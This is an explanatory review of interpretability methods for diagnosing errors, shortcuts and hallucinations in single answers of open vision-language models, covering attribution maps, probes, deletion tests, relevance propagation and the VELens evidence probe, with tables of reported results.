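# Diagnosing errors, shortcuts and hallucinations in multimodal language models from their neurons and tokens

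## What does it mean to audit one answer of a multimodal model?

A multimodal large language model (multimodal LLM) takes images, audio or video as well as text, and writes text. Researchers usually call it a vision-language model when the other input is images. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, read documents and describe scenes. The models sometimes answer wrongly, answer without using the image, or describe things that the image does not contain.

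Auditing one answer means taking one image, one question and the model's answer, and looking inside the model for whatever produced that answer. This requires access to the model's weights and internal activations, so nearly all the work uses open models, most of them with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. It is mostly unknown how far the findings apply to much larger commercial systems.

### From an image and a question to an answer

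*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) describes the usual design as a vision encoder joined to a large language model by a small bridge module. The vision encoder, a neural network, cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. The bridge converts these vectors into the format the language model takes as input. In Qwen3-VL, a widely studied open model family, the bridge is a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one (Qwen, 2025).

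The resulting vectors are the visual tokens. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, they enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) studies a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a view 336 pixels wide into 576 visual tokens.

From here on, the language model treats image and text alike. It holds one vector per token, called the hidden state, and each layer updates that vector in two steps. First, attention heads copy information between token positions, so a head at the word "colour" can bring in information from the image patches that show the object. Then a feed-forward (MLP) layer, made of thousands of units called neurons, processes each position separately. Lin and colleagues cite research that treats MLP layers as a kind of memory from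 which the model retrieves facts and word meanings. Each step adds its result to the hidden state, so the final vector is a sum of many contributions, and it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed.

At the last position the model multiplies the final hidden state *h* by an output matrix *W* that has one row for every entry in its vocabulary. The product is a list of raw scores, the logits, and the model turns them into probabilities:

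p(v) = exp(logit_v) / Σ_u exp(logit_u), where logit_v is the entry of *Wh* for token v.

The model picks a token (in most of these experiments the one with the highest score, or logit), appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. A one-word answer therefore depends on a single comparison of logits, and auditing it means finding out what made one token's logit the highest.

### A red light that the model calls green

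Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) open *Encoded but Unused* with a red traffic light that a model calls "green". They made the picture with an image generator, so the case illustrates a type of error and has no measurements of its own. They print the question in full as an example of their experimental format. The model has to give the traffic light's colour by outputting exactly one of eleven colours listed in random order.

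If the lamp is tiny or blurred, the vision encoder or the bridge may lose its colour, so that no visual token carries "red". Alternatively, the tokens covering the lamp may carry "red" but later layers fail to use it, either because no attention head moves the colour to the position where the model writes its answer or because another signal outweighs it there. The wording alone may also have made "green" more likely, because "traffic light" and "green" often occur together in text.

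A guess from the wording is compatible with both of the other explanations. The model may rely on the wording because it has no evidence of the colour and must still output one of the eleven options, or it may follow the wording despite having good evidence. If we delete the image and the model still answers "green", we learn that the wording is enough to produce that answer, but not whether "red" had reached the visual tokens when the image was there.

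All of these routes produce the same word, but they need different repairs. Veikherman and colleagues argue that missing evidence calls for a better vision encoder, while unused evidence calls for better ways of locating and routing what the model already encodes. They estimate that unused evidence accounts for most errors in the two models they tested. Neither repair is obviously right for a model that has learned to answer from the question, and the training data are a more natural place to start in that case.

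### Error, shortcut and hallucination

Error is the simplest of the three terms because identifying one takes only the model's answer and a correct label. If X is the image and question together, f(X) is the model's answer and Y is the correct answer, then an error occurs when f(X) ≠ Y.

A hallucination is output that asserts something the image does not support. Some definitions are broader. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also includes contradictions of established world knowledge, such as taking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. It sorts contradictions of the image by level, into wrong objects (apples described as peaches), wrong attributes of correctly identified objects, and wrong relations or scenes. The green light is an attribute-level hallucination. The survey calls all contradictions of the image "faithfulness"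 hallucinations. This term can be confusing because in interpretability research, faithfulness means the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

A shortcut is a route to an answer that bypasses the evidence the question is meant to test. *GridVQA-X* (2026) uses the standard comparison to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from the people watching. It describes keyword shortcuts in vision-language models, in which the model maps a noun, colour or shape in the question straight to a likely answer. *Chimera* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can rely on language. In one, the model recalls a fact from its training and ignores the diagram; in the other, it follows superficial patterns in the question or the answer options. The benchmark can also be at fault, because a question may contain enough information to be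 answered without the image (*TopoPerception*, 2025). *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) traces the problem back to work by Goyal and colleagues on early visual question answering models, which relied more on text than on vision.

Errors and hallucinations are properties of a model's output, whereas a shortcut is a way of reaching it, so the terms can overlap. A model that answers "green" from the wording of the question alone has taken a shortcut. The answer is also an error and a hallucination if the lamp is red, but if the lamp is green, the answer is correct and the shortcut can't be detected from it. A model that misreads a blurred red lamp as green has made an error and hallucinated without taking a shortcut. A model can also hallucinate while answering the question correctly, for example by adding that a pedestrian is crossing an empty street. When asked which company makes the car in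 a picture, a model may describe the car accurately but answer wrongly because it doesn't know the manufacturer.

### Reading, attributing and intervening

The tools for auditing an answer combine three operations: reading the model's internal states, attributing the output to parts of the input or the model, and intervening to test the attribution. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of text-only models, covers much the same operations, with categories that include scoring input tokens, probing and deciphering hidden vectors, and perturbing components.

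Reading means finding out what information a hidden state contains. The method that takes the least computation is the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from the middle of the model through the output matrix *W* as if it came from the last layer and produces a ranking of words. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that, on visual tokens, the top words relate each image patch to a textual concept. Veikherman and colleagues applied the lens to LLaVA-1.6-7B and found that tokens on a white plate give nothing useful in the early layers, but give "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For the traffic light, one would check whether "red" ranks above "green" at the tokens covering the lamp. Because the visual tokens come before the question and each position can draw only on earlier ones, whatever the lens finds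 at these tokens came from the image, not from the wording of the question.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from many labelled examples, such as lamps with known colours, then apply to the case at hand. It can detect information that the logit lens misses because the information doesn't match any word. Veikherman and colleagues treat a probe's result as only a proxy for whether the information is present, because a probe may succeed by relying on a spurious cue or fail even when the information is there. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active concepts, are another way to read hidden states.

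Attribution scores each patch, word, neuron or head by how much it contributed to this particular output, "green". Attention weights are an obvious but disputed source of such scores. Lin and colleagues cite several studies warning against equating attention with explanation, while granting that it helps in forming hypotheses. Gradient methods instead calculate how much the logit would change if each input changed very slightly. Researchers can extend attribution into a path from layer to layer by using transcoders, which are sparse replacements for the MLP layers.

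An intervention means changing part of the input or the model's internals and running the model again. The bluntest form is ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component or a region of the input to see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also replace an activation with the one from a different image, or push it in a chosen direction, which is called steering.

Only intervention supports a causal claim. Suppose a probe finds "red" at the lamp and an attention map shows a head focused there. The colour could still be in a hidden state that no later layer uses, and the head could be copying the lamp's position rather than its colour. Saying that some part caused the answer "green" means that the answer would have been different if that part had been different and everything else the same. Readings from a single run don't include that comparison. Gradients come closer, but they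 measure a slope at one point, so using them to predict the effect of removing a part entirely is extrapolation. Neural networks are easy to experiment on because one can repeat the same computation with exactly one change.

Some recent models, including Qwen3-VL, feed visual information into the language model twice, at the input and again at deeper layers. Both entries normally carry the same image, so the information behind a correct answer could have come through either. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, gave the edited version to one entry and the original to the other, and asked the model for the object's colour. They made 128 such edits across 64 photographs.

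| Model | Answers that change when only the input entry gets the edit | Answers that change when only the deeper entries get it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B | 5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B | 65–74% | none |

As a control, the model was also asked about a second, unedited object in each photograph, and at most four of those answers changed in any condition. This suggests that the edit wasn't just pushing the model towards "blue" in general.

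Interventions can also mislead. Lee and colleagues note that perturbed inputs are often unlike the model's training data, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Results can also be hard to interpret even when they are in the expected direction. To test their probe, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from text tokens to the patches of the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. The difference supports the probe, but it doesn't explain why the 12% were corrected. The probe may have missed evidence in those cases. About three quarters of the errors that should have been fixable also remained uncorrected.

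### What an audit adds to a benchmark score

A benchmark runs a model on thousands of labelled questions and reports the share it gets right. This is the right way to compare models or track progress, but it doesn't show where the failures come from. Two models with the same score can fail for unrelated reasons, and a model's score can stay the same when the way it works changes. In another of Du and colleagues' experiments, on synthetic striped shapes, slightly blurring the image at the input entry of Qwen3-VL-32B left every answer correct on ordinary inputs. But a conflicting stripe direction at the deeper entries then switched 81% of answers, up from 20% with a sharp image.

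Audits also depend on benchmarks, because an audit of one answer cannot show how common a fault is. To measure that, researchers have to repeat the audit over a labelled set of errors, which a benchmark provides.

### Two general toolkits

*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) is one of the early tools for this kind of inspection. In a chat window, a user uploads an image, asks a question and examines the answer in three ways. The attention view shows, for any layer and head, how strongly a word of the answer attends to each image patch. Relevancy maps pass scores backward from an output token through the language model and the vision encoder, and display the result as a heat map over the image. The causal view takes the image tokens that received the most attention for a chosen word (50 in the published example) and infers a graph of dependencies among them from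 the last layer's attention. It then searches outward through the graph for a small set of tokens that would change the word if masked.

It was tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Given the same picture of a garbage truck, the model said the door was open or closed depending on how the question was phrased, and the relevancy scores were higher for the text than for the image. With a picture of a man in a yellow shirt, the scores were higher for the image. The answer stayed the same when the question was rephrased and changed correctly when the shirt was recoloured. The model would have scored full marks on both pictures in a benchmark that happened to use the phrasing that produced the right answer about the truck.

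These are two hand-picked cases. The causal view only predicts which tokens matter, using the attention values of one layer, so the user still has to mask those tokens to check the prediction. The most convincing evidence in the demonstration comes from the image editor, because recolouring a shirt is an intervention on the model's input.

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, addressed a more practical obstacle, which was that earlier toolkits each supported only one model. Their toolkit, VLM-Lens, extracts the output of any layer from 16 base models and more than 30 variants and saves it to a database. To demonstrate it, they trained probes on the middle and last layers of eight models to answer questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes. They also trained a control for each probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the real probe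 does no better than the control, its accuracy comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. Probes on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect in many categories, while those on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than their controls. Colour was the easiest attribute to recover across models.

That last result bears only indirectly on the traffic light. Sheta and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all input tokens before probing, so their probes can show that a model holds colour information somewhere, but not that it ties the colour to the right object. This matters because several colours in a scene can compete for one answer, as a second experiment suggests. They printed colour words in a second colour on a background of a third, and found all three colours in LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states. The colour each word named was more prominent than the colour of its letters.

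According to its paper, VLM-Lens also does not directly support interpreting attention or tracing circuits (the groups of components that carry out a task together), and the way it runs models and stores results rules out gradient-based saliency maps. Anyone who wants to know which patches or words raised the score of "green" has to write that code themselves.

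## Which parts of the image and the prompt did an answer depend on?

A multimodal model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can depend on different parts of the image and the prompt. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, give the example caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree". The word "cat" should depend on different image patches than "banana", and "a" may hardly depend on the image. Token-level attribution therefore scores the input separately for each output token.

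The input has three parts, because the model also reads what it has already written:

p(y_t | image, prompt, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Attribution is difficult mainly because each word in an answer can also depend on the words the model has already generated. Researchers designed the older attribution methods for image classifiers, which produce a single label and have no earlier output to account for.

### Attention, gradients and a study of colour answers

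Attention maps are the easiest to get, since the model already computes attention weights. Averaging the weights over all heads gives one map per output token, but that map can highlight the wrong part of the image. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) reports that when LLaVA was asked the colour of a dog in a photograph, the average attention was higher on a pillow than on the dog. An attention weight doesn't show what the head copies from a position, or whether that content favours the answer.

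Yu and Ananiadou therefore scored the copied content. Inside one head, each position contributes a vector *v*, which is its transformed hidden state multiplied by its attention weight. They added this vector to the hidden state *h* at the last position and calculated how much the log-probability of the answer *b* rose:

S = log p(b | h + v) − log p(b | h)

Yu and Ananiadou used animal photographs and questions such as "What is the color of the dog?". In 200 cases they inspected by eye, the highest-scoring positions lay on the animal. The vectors from the top 20 positions also ranked the correct colour far above a random one. When the question named a different animal, total attention to these positions fell from 0.807 to 0.564. They hypothesise that heads in the deeper layers match the animal in the question to the patches that show it, then copy the colour from those patches.

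The method needs a single run of the model, whereas masking each of LLaVA's 24 × 24 patches in turn needs 577. However, its score ignores what later layers do with the copied vector. The researchers also used the method to diagnose an error in which LLaVA called the left of two bottles red. The map highlighted the bottom of the left bottle, so they concluded that the model had used too few patches of the correct bottle and had not confused left with right. That is a reasonable reading of one heat map, but recolouring the right-hand bottle would have tested it directly.

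Chen and colleagues argue that gradient-based maps accumulate noise over long outputs and that the influence of the text distorts them. Computing these maps also takes a lot of memory. One gradient-based method, iGOS++, needed 97 GB to explain captions from a 7-billion-parameter model.

### How earlier words leak into a later word's map

Token Activation Map (TAM), which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Token Activation mAP to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, starts from the logit lens but uses it in the opposite direction. Instead of looking up which words rank highest at a patch, it fixes the word and compares the patches. If *z_i* is the hidden state of visual token *i* and *k* is the target word's row in the output matrix *W*, the patch's score is

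a_i = (W z_i)_k

Maps for different words overlap far more than they should. In the supplement to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, the raw maps for "with" and for a full stop are bright enough to overshadow those for objects. The supplement also reports that tokens more closely related in the text tend to have more similar maps (a correlation of −0.36 between relatedness and the distance between maps, when each token is paired with the one most closely related to it).

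Li and colleagues attribute the overlap to context, because each word depends on earlier words, and activations that belong to those words interfere with its explanation. But words can't alter the visual tokens that come before them, so every word's map is computed from the same vectors. Words with similar rows in *W* will produce similar maps, and anything the visual tokens have in common will appear in the maps for many words.

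Methods that pass scores backward from the output can misassign credit more directly. When the model generates "banana", it can attend to the word "cat", so some of the credit for "banana" passes through that word to the image patches showing the cat. Those patches may have influenced the sentence, but they aren't evidence that the image contains a banana.

TAM computes a map for the target token and for each text token before it, including those in the prompt. It then combines the earlier tokens' maps, weighting each by its token's relevance to the target, and subtracts the result from the target's map. Finally, a filter sorts the scores in each small neighbourhood and weights them by rank, which removes isolated bright patches. The display shows the relevance of the prompt's words and the image patches on the same scale, so a user can compare them.

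Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, refine TAM and write their version of the subtraction as

Â = Σ_j α_j A_j

R = A − βÂ, with β = ⟨A, Â⟩ / ⟨Â, Â⟩

Here *A* is the target's map, the *A_j* are the earlier maps, and *β* is the factor that scales the context map to best fit *A*. In an invented example, the map for "bananas" has 0.8 on the bananas and 0.6 on the cat, while the context map has 0.2 and 1.0. Then *β* is about 0.73, and subtraction leaves 0.65 on the bananas and −0.13 on the cat. The method sets the negative value to zero.

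The same operation can delete real evidence when two words should point to the same patches, as in "green bananas". Liang and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the largest weights *α_j* to earlier tokens whose predicted next words have least in common with the target token's.

The supplement reports scores for the maps on seven models and three captioning datasets. One score measures how well the maps for nouns overlap with the objects, another measures whether the maps for function words such as "the" are dark, and a third combines the two. TAM's combined score was 31–41%, compared with 24–34% for the raw maps. On some datasets, nearly all the gain came from the function words. With Qwen2-VL-2B on GranDf, for example, the object score rose only from 17.9% to 18.7%, while the function-word score rose from 62% to 89%. Liang and colleagues later raised the combined score for that model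 and dataset from 30.8% to 37.2%, partly by averaging maps over transformed copies of the image.

As a placebo test, Li and colleagues replaced the target's map with that of a random earlier token before applying the subtraction. The object score on COCO captions fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of its normal value, so the procedure doesn't produce object-shaped maps from arbitrary input. But all these scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with where a person would expect the evidence to be. This makes them awkward for auditing an error, because the error may be that the model ignored the object.

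### Does removing the highlighted patches change the answer?

A deletion test checks a map against the model's behaviour. For the red traffic light that a model calls "green", suppose a map ranks all 576 patches by their contribution to "green". We remove the top tenth of the patches, run the model again and compare the result with what happens when we remove a random tenth.

| Input (invented numbers) | Probability of "green" |
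|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.80 |
| Without the 58 top-ranked patches | 0.25 |
| Without 58 random patches (average of 20 draws) | 0.74 |

Removing the top-ranked patches lowered the answer's probability by 0.55, while removing random ones lowered it by only 0.06, so the map does identify patches that matter to the answer. If random removal had also brought the probability down to 0.30, we would have learned very little from the map. If the probability had stayed at 0.80 in both cases, either the map would be wrong or "green" would have come from the wording of the prompt, and removing the entire image would help to determine which.

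Removing the top-ranked patches can hide a whole object, because they tend to clump together. Randomly chosen patches are scattered, so removing them leaves most objects recognisable. A fairer control would remove a clump of the same shape from elsewhere in the image.

Researchers repeat the deletion at many sizes and report the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the top-ranked regions first, so a higher area is better.

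The standard objection is Lee and colleagues' warning about perturbed inputs. Holes in the photograph might make "green" less likely because the picture looks strange, rather than because evidence is missing. A grey rectangle might even look like an object. The random control partly answers this, since it also contains holes and a generic reaction to damage should appear in both conditions, but it doesn't help if the reaction depends on where the hole is. One can also fill the holes in several ways (a blur, an average colour, a plausible background) and trust only the results that hold for every fill. The cleanest option is to replace the evidence with a natural alternative, such as a lamp of another colour, although this tests a specific hypothesis and can't rank hundreds of patches.

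The supplement to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* goes further and argues that such tests are invalid for these models. The tests work for a classifier because masking a region changes its confidence in a fixed class. Masking changes the text that a multimodal LLM generates, so the token under study may disappear or appear in a different context, leaving no pair of confidences to compare. The supplement adds that the test takes an unacceptable amount of computation, because it needs a new run for every token and every proportion of the image removed.

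If the model writes a new answer for each altered input, the target word may disappear, but keeping the earlier output words fixed prevents this. Chen and colleagues feed the model its original words up to the target and read off the probability of the original token, even if the model would now write a different one. Liang and colleagues define their response score with the same fixed prefix. The problem hardly arises for one-word answers, which have no earlier output words to change.

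Fixing the words does leave a smaller version of the problem. If we mask the cat and still force the model to continue from "A cat is perched on a", we are measuring its behaviour on a combination of image and text that it would never have produced itself. I would put more trust in deletion results for short answers than for the end of a long caption. <!-- -->

### EAGLE: searching for a small set of regions

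Chen and colleagues build deletion and insertion into the attribution itself. Their method, EAGLE, treats the model as a black box and needs only its output probabilities. It divides the image into a set *V* of small regions that follow visible edges, then looks for a subset *S* that scores well on two measures. For chosen token positions t_1, …, t_n with original tokens v_1, …, v_n, these are:

insight(S) = Σ_i p(y_{t_i} = v_i | S, prompt, y_{<t_i})

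necessity(S) = Σ_i [1 − p(y_{t_i} = v_i | V∖S, prompt, y_{<t_i})]

Insight measures sufficiency, which is whether the model still produces the tokens when it is given only *S*. Necessity measures whether it stops producing them when it is given everything except *S*. The objective is their sum, F(S) = insight(S) + necessity(S). For one token with a probability of 0.7 from *S* alone and 0.2 without *S* (invented numbers), F is 0.7 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2.

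Sufficiency and necessity scores differ when evidence is redundant. If a street has two red lights, either may be sufficient for the answer "red", but neither is necessary. Only the two lights together score highly on both measures.

There are too many subsets to test them all, so EAGLE searches greedily. It first picks the region with the highest F on its own, then repeatedly adds the region that gives the highest F in combination with those already picked, until it has ranked them all. This takes N(N + 1)/2 evaluations for N regions, or 1,275 for 50. EAGLE took about 436 seconds to explain a caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for two gradient-based methods, but it used less memory (18 GB, compared with 47 and 97 GB).

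EAGLE beat the other methods on insertion and deletion for every model tested. This result is less impressive because EAGLE's search optimises the quantity that these tests measure. Adding up F along the ranking gives almost exactly the insertion score minus the deletion score.

The Pointing Game is more independent. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object that the word names. Chen and colleagues report gains over TAM of 36.42% when the target is a box around the object and 42.63% when it is the object's exact outline. These are differences in percentage points, averaged over three models. The box results show where they come from:

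| Model | TAM | iGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% | 67% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 58% | 58% | 81% |

EAGLE is the best of the methods, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures, because much of its average lead comes from TAM's poor result on LLaVA. On the two newer models, EAGLE leads TAM by 23–24 points. Its lead over iGOS++ is 10–23 points across all three models.

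To study hallucinations, Chen and colleagues used RePOPE, a relabelled benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. They kept only the questions a model had answered wrongly, whether the wrong answer was "yes" or "no", and ran the search on the first token of the correct answer. If the model had wrongly answered "yes", EAGLE ranked the regions by how much they supported "no". They then removed the regions that worked against the correct answer and recorded how much of the image they had to remove before the model's answer changed.

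With EAGLE, removing at most 10% of the image regions corrected 77.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 73.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 80.0% of InternVL3.5-4B's. The best competing method for each model corrected 35–39%. On average, EAGLE had to remove between 7% and 14% of the regions to correct an error.

So most of these errors depend on a small part of the image: the model answers correctly when that part is removed. It is harder to say whether that part caused the hallucination, because the search uses the correct answer and tries many combinations. It may sometimes find a region whose removal tips a close decision for unrelated reasons. Measuring how often the same search, under the same limits, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one would help show how much this matters. Because the search needs the correct answer, it can help diagnose known errors but can't find new ones.

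### Image or language?

A common way to measure reliance on the image is to remove it and see how far a token's probability falls. Chen and colleagues object that the probability may rise and then fall as regions are added, so the two endpoints can hide a strong effect in between. EAGLE instead follows the probability along its whole ranking π:

I_t = Σ_r [p(y_t | π_{1:r}) − min_j p(y_t | π_{1:j})]

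Every term also conditions on the prompt and the earlier words. If adding four regions in turn gives "bananas" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, its score is 0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.7. A token that stays between 0.90 and 0.92 scores close to zero, which points to language priors: the text alone makes it likely. (These numbers are invented too.)

The score measures what the image adds once the earlier words are in place, so a word can score low even if the answer depended on the image. For example, the model may not need the image to write "tree" after "a banana", but it may have needed the image to write "banana". Even when the score is high, the model may be relying on the wrong part of the image.

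Repetition is an extreme case of a model relying on its earlier words more than on the image. *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Samyoun, Xiao and Du, 2026) shows a picture of four goats for which a model wrote "goat" 12 times. Average attention was low for the repeated word, and no attention head stood out, so it gave little indication of which mentions matched a goat in the picture. In a crowded street scene, average attention was 0.018 for a potted plant that did not exist and 0.021 for a real water bottle, a gap too small to base a sensible threshold on.

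Their alternative, SHAPLENS, handles the two problems separately. For repeated words, it compares each word's probability at several layers with the real image and with a blank one, and flags the word if the real image raises the probability too little. For hallucinated objects, it divides the object's supposed location into patches and measures how closely each patch's hidden state matches the word. It then adds the patches in many random orders and scores each by how much it improves the best match so far, on average, which approximates a Shapley value from game theory. This score measures similarity between internal vectors, so a high score doesn't show that the model used the patch.

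On images from the ADE dataset, SHAPLENS identified objects hallucinated by LLaVA-1.5-7B with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91, compared with 0.11 for a baseline that used attention from the last layer. The same baseline scored 0.82 with the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. Such a large difference between two similar models suggests that the baseline's threshold was badly set for one of them, so the 0.11 probably exaggerates how uninformative attention is. A later section covers the separate question of whether attention can predict that an answer is correct.

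### Relevance propagation, and using it to change the answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit of the chosen token and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. The basic rule for the relevance Φ of unit *j* in layer ℓ is

Φ_j^ℓ = Σ_i [a_j W_ji / Σ_k a_k W_ki] Φ_i^{ℓ+1}

where *a_j* is the unit's activation and *W_ji* is the weight connecting it to unit *i* above. If a unit with relevance 10 received inputs of 3 and 2, they get 6 and 4. Attention and normalisation layers need rules of their own. The total stays approximately constant from layer to layer, so one can add up the relevance of all image tokens and all text tokens and compare them. Raw gradients don't allow this, because they measure slopes and don't sum to the logit.

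*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) measured the image's share of relevance on 100 questions about objects that were present in the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share averaged only 0.10, and 27% of the image's relevance fell inside the box around the object the question was about.

LIME (unrelated to the older explanation method of that name) uses this relevance measurement to intervene on the model. Before the model writes each token, LIME adds small adjustments to the keys and values, the vectors that attention heads use to select tokens and copy information from them. It chooses the adjustments by gradient descent, usually in seven steps, to raise the relevance of the image tokens, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. It discards the adjustments once the token is written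 and never changes the model's weights.

On POPE, a yes/no benchmark of object presence, LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on COCO images from 79.8% to 87.9%. The gain for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much smaller, from 85.3% to 86.4%. In free descriptions, measured with the caption benchmark CHAIR, the share of LLaVA's outputs containing a hallucinated object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but recall of real objects also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of outputs with hallucinations fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and recall rose from 55.1% to 56.5%. LIME also helped audio models, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to vision.

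The controls are the most interesting part for diagnosis. Allouche and Keshet kept the optimisation the same and changed only which tokens gained or lost relevance, on questions about objects that were present:

| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More relevance to random tokens | 83.4% |
| More to all image tokens (LIME) | 90.4% |
| More to the tokens showing the object | 92.1% |
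| Less to all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Less to the tokens showing the object | 79.8% |

Random targets had almost no effect, so the gain doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Reducing the relevance of the object alone did more harm than reducing the relevance of the whole image, which fits the idea that the object's tokens contain the evidence. But the correct answer to all of these questions is "yes", so anything that made the model more likely to answer "yes" would also have scored well. Results also improved on the full benchmark, where half the difficulty is rejecting absent objects, so a bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

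The results support the view that relevance does more than describe the computation, since shifting it in a chosen direction shifts accuracy the same way. They are weaker evidence about individual errors. LIME corrected LLaVA's answers to 23 of the 34 questions it originally got wrong in the sample of 100. The image's share of relevance rose by 0.121 on average in those 23 cases, but by only 0.031 in the 11 that stayed wrong. The visual tokens may lack usable evidence in those 11 cases, or the optimisation may have failed to shift the model. LIME also makes LLaVA about nine times slower, which matters less for auditing one answer than for everyday use.

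## Did the model fail to see the evidence, or fail to use it?

Some of LLaVA's errors remained after LIME pushed the model towards the image, and Veikherman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that could explain them. In a representation failure, the model's internal vectors lack the evidence needed for the correct answer. In a utilisation failure, the vectors contain that evidence, but the model still answers wrongly.

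A repair for one of these faults may not fix the other. In the traffic-light example, if the encoder lost the lamp's colour, more attention to the lamp won't recover it. A better encoder won't help if the visual tokens already encode the colour red.

### How VELens looks for evidence

Nobody can directly observe whether a set of vectors contains enough evidence for an answer, so Veikherman and colleagues built VELens, a probe that estimates this for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They ran it on 6,074 photographs in which human annotators had outlined the objects and listed their attributes.

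VELens applies the logit lens to each visual token on the object at every layer, and so obtains a ranking of the whole vocabulary. It looks up the correct word in several spellings, because the vocabulary has separate entries for "red" and "Red", and keeps the best rank, *r*. Then it compares that rank with those of the competing words, which for colour are the other ten options. The score of visual token *k* at layer *l* is

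s_l(k) = (1 / |T⁻|) Σ_{u ∈ T⁻} 1[rank_l(k, u) > r_l(k)]

where T⁻ is the set of competing words and the bracket equals 1 if competitor *u* ranks below the correct word and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of competitors that the correct word beats. In an invented example with one spelling per word, "red" ranks 40th at a patch on the lamp, "green" ranks 25th and the other nine colours rank below 100th. "Red" beats nine of its ten competitors and scores 0.9.

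Averaging over the object's tokens gives one number per layer. A logistic regression uses the numbers from all layers to predict whether evidence for the attribute is present. Each attribute value, such as "red", has its own regression, trained on annotators' lists of the attributes that each object does or does not have.

Colour evidence is little use if the model can't tell which object the question is about, so another probe tests for evidence of the object itself. The best method for this was to measure whether the object's name in the question attends more densely to patches inside the annotated region than to those outside it. An error counts as a utilisation failure only if the probes detect both colour and object evidence.

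The combined probe separated attributes that an object has from attributes that it lacks with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random attribute the object has scores higher than a random one it lacks. Comparing the correct word with its competitors made a large difference. On colours in LLaVA, the rank-based probe reached 0.97, while a method that used the highest probability the logit lens gave to the correct word reached 0.79. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the full hidden states reached 0.93 and roughly matched VELens on Qwen.

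These scores cover all the test objects, including those the models described correctly. The diagnosis concerns only the errors, which probably come from harder images. Those images aren't labeled for whether they contain the evidence, so the probe's accuracy on errors is unknown.

### Bounding the true rate with an imperfect probe

Let μ be the true share of errors that are utilisation failures. The obvious estimate is the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence, but the probe makes mistakes in both directions. To limit the damage, Veikherman and colleagues edited each image in two ways that leave the correct answer unchanged. They weakened the evidence by adding noise to the object, and strengthened it by blurring everything else. Their theorem gives

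1 − P(miss, original) / P(miss, weakened) ≤ μ ≤ P(find, original) / P(find, strengthened)

where every probability is a share of the original errors, and "find" and "miss" are the probe's two possible results.

The theorem depends on an assumption that they call probe dominance:

P(find, original | evidence present) ≥ P(find, strengthened)

P(miss, original | evidence absent) ≥ P(miss, weakened)

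When evidence is really present, the probe must find it at least as often as it does after the highlighting. When an error really lacks evidence, the probe must find none at least as often as it does after the noise.

The probe's misses on the original images include its misses on errors where the evidence is absent, so P(miss, original) is at least (1 − μ) × P(miss, original | evidence absent). By the assumption, that is at least (1 − μ) × P(miss, weakened), and rearranging gives the lower bound. The same argument applied to the probe's finds gives the upper bound.

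Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe misses the evidence in 20% of errors, misses it in 80% after we partly cover the object, and finds it in 95% after we highlight the object. The lower bound on the share of errors in which the model saw the evidence is then 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75%, and the upper bound is 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. The raw estimate of 80% lies between them.

On the real data, the estimates were:

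| Model | Errors with evidence, by the probe | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

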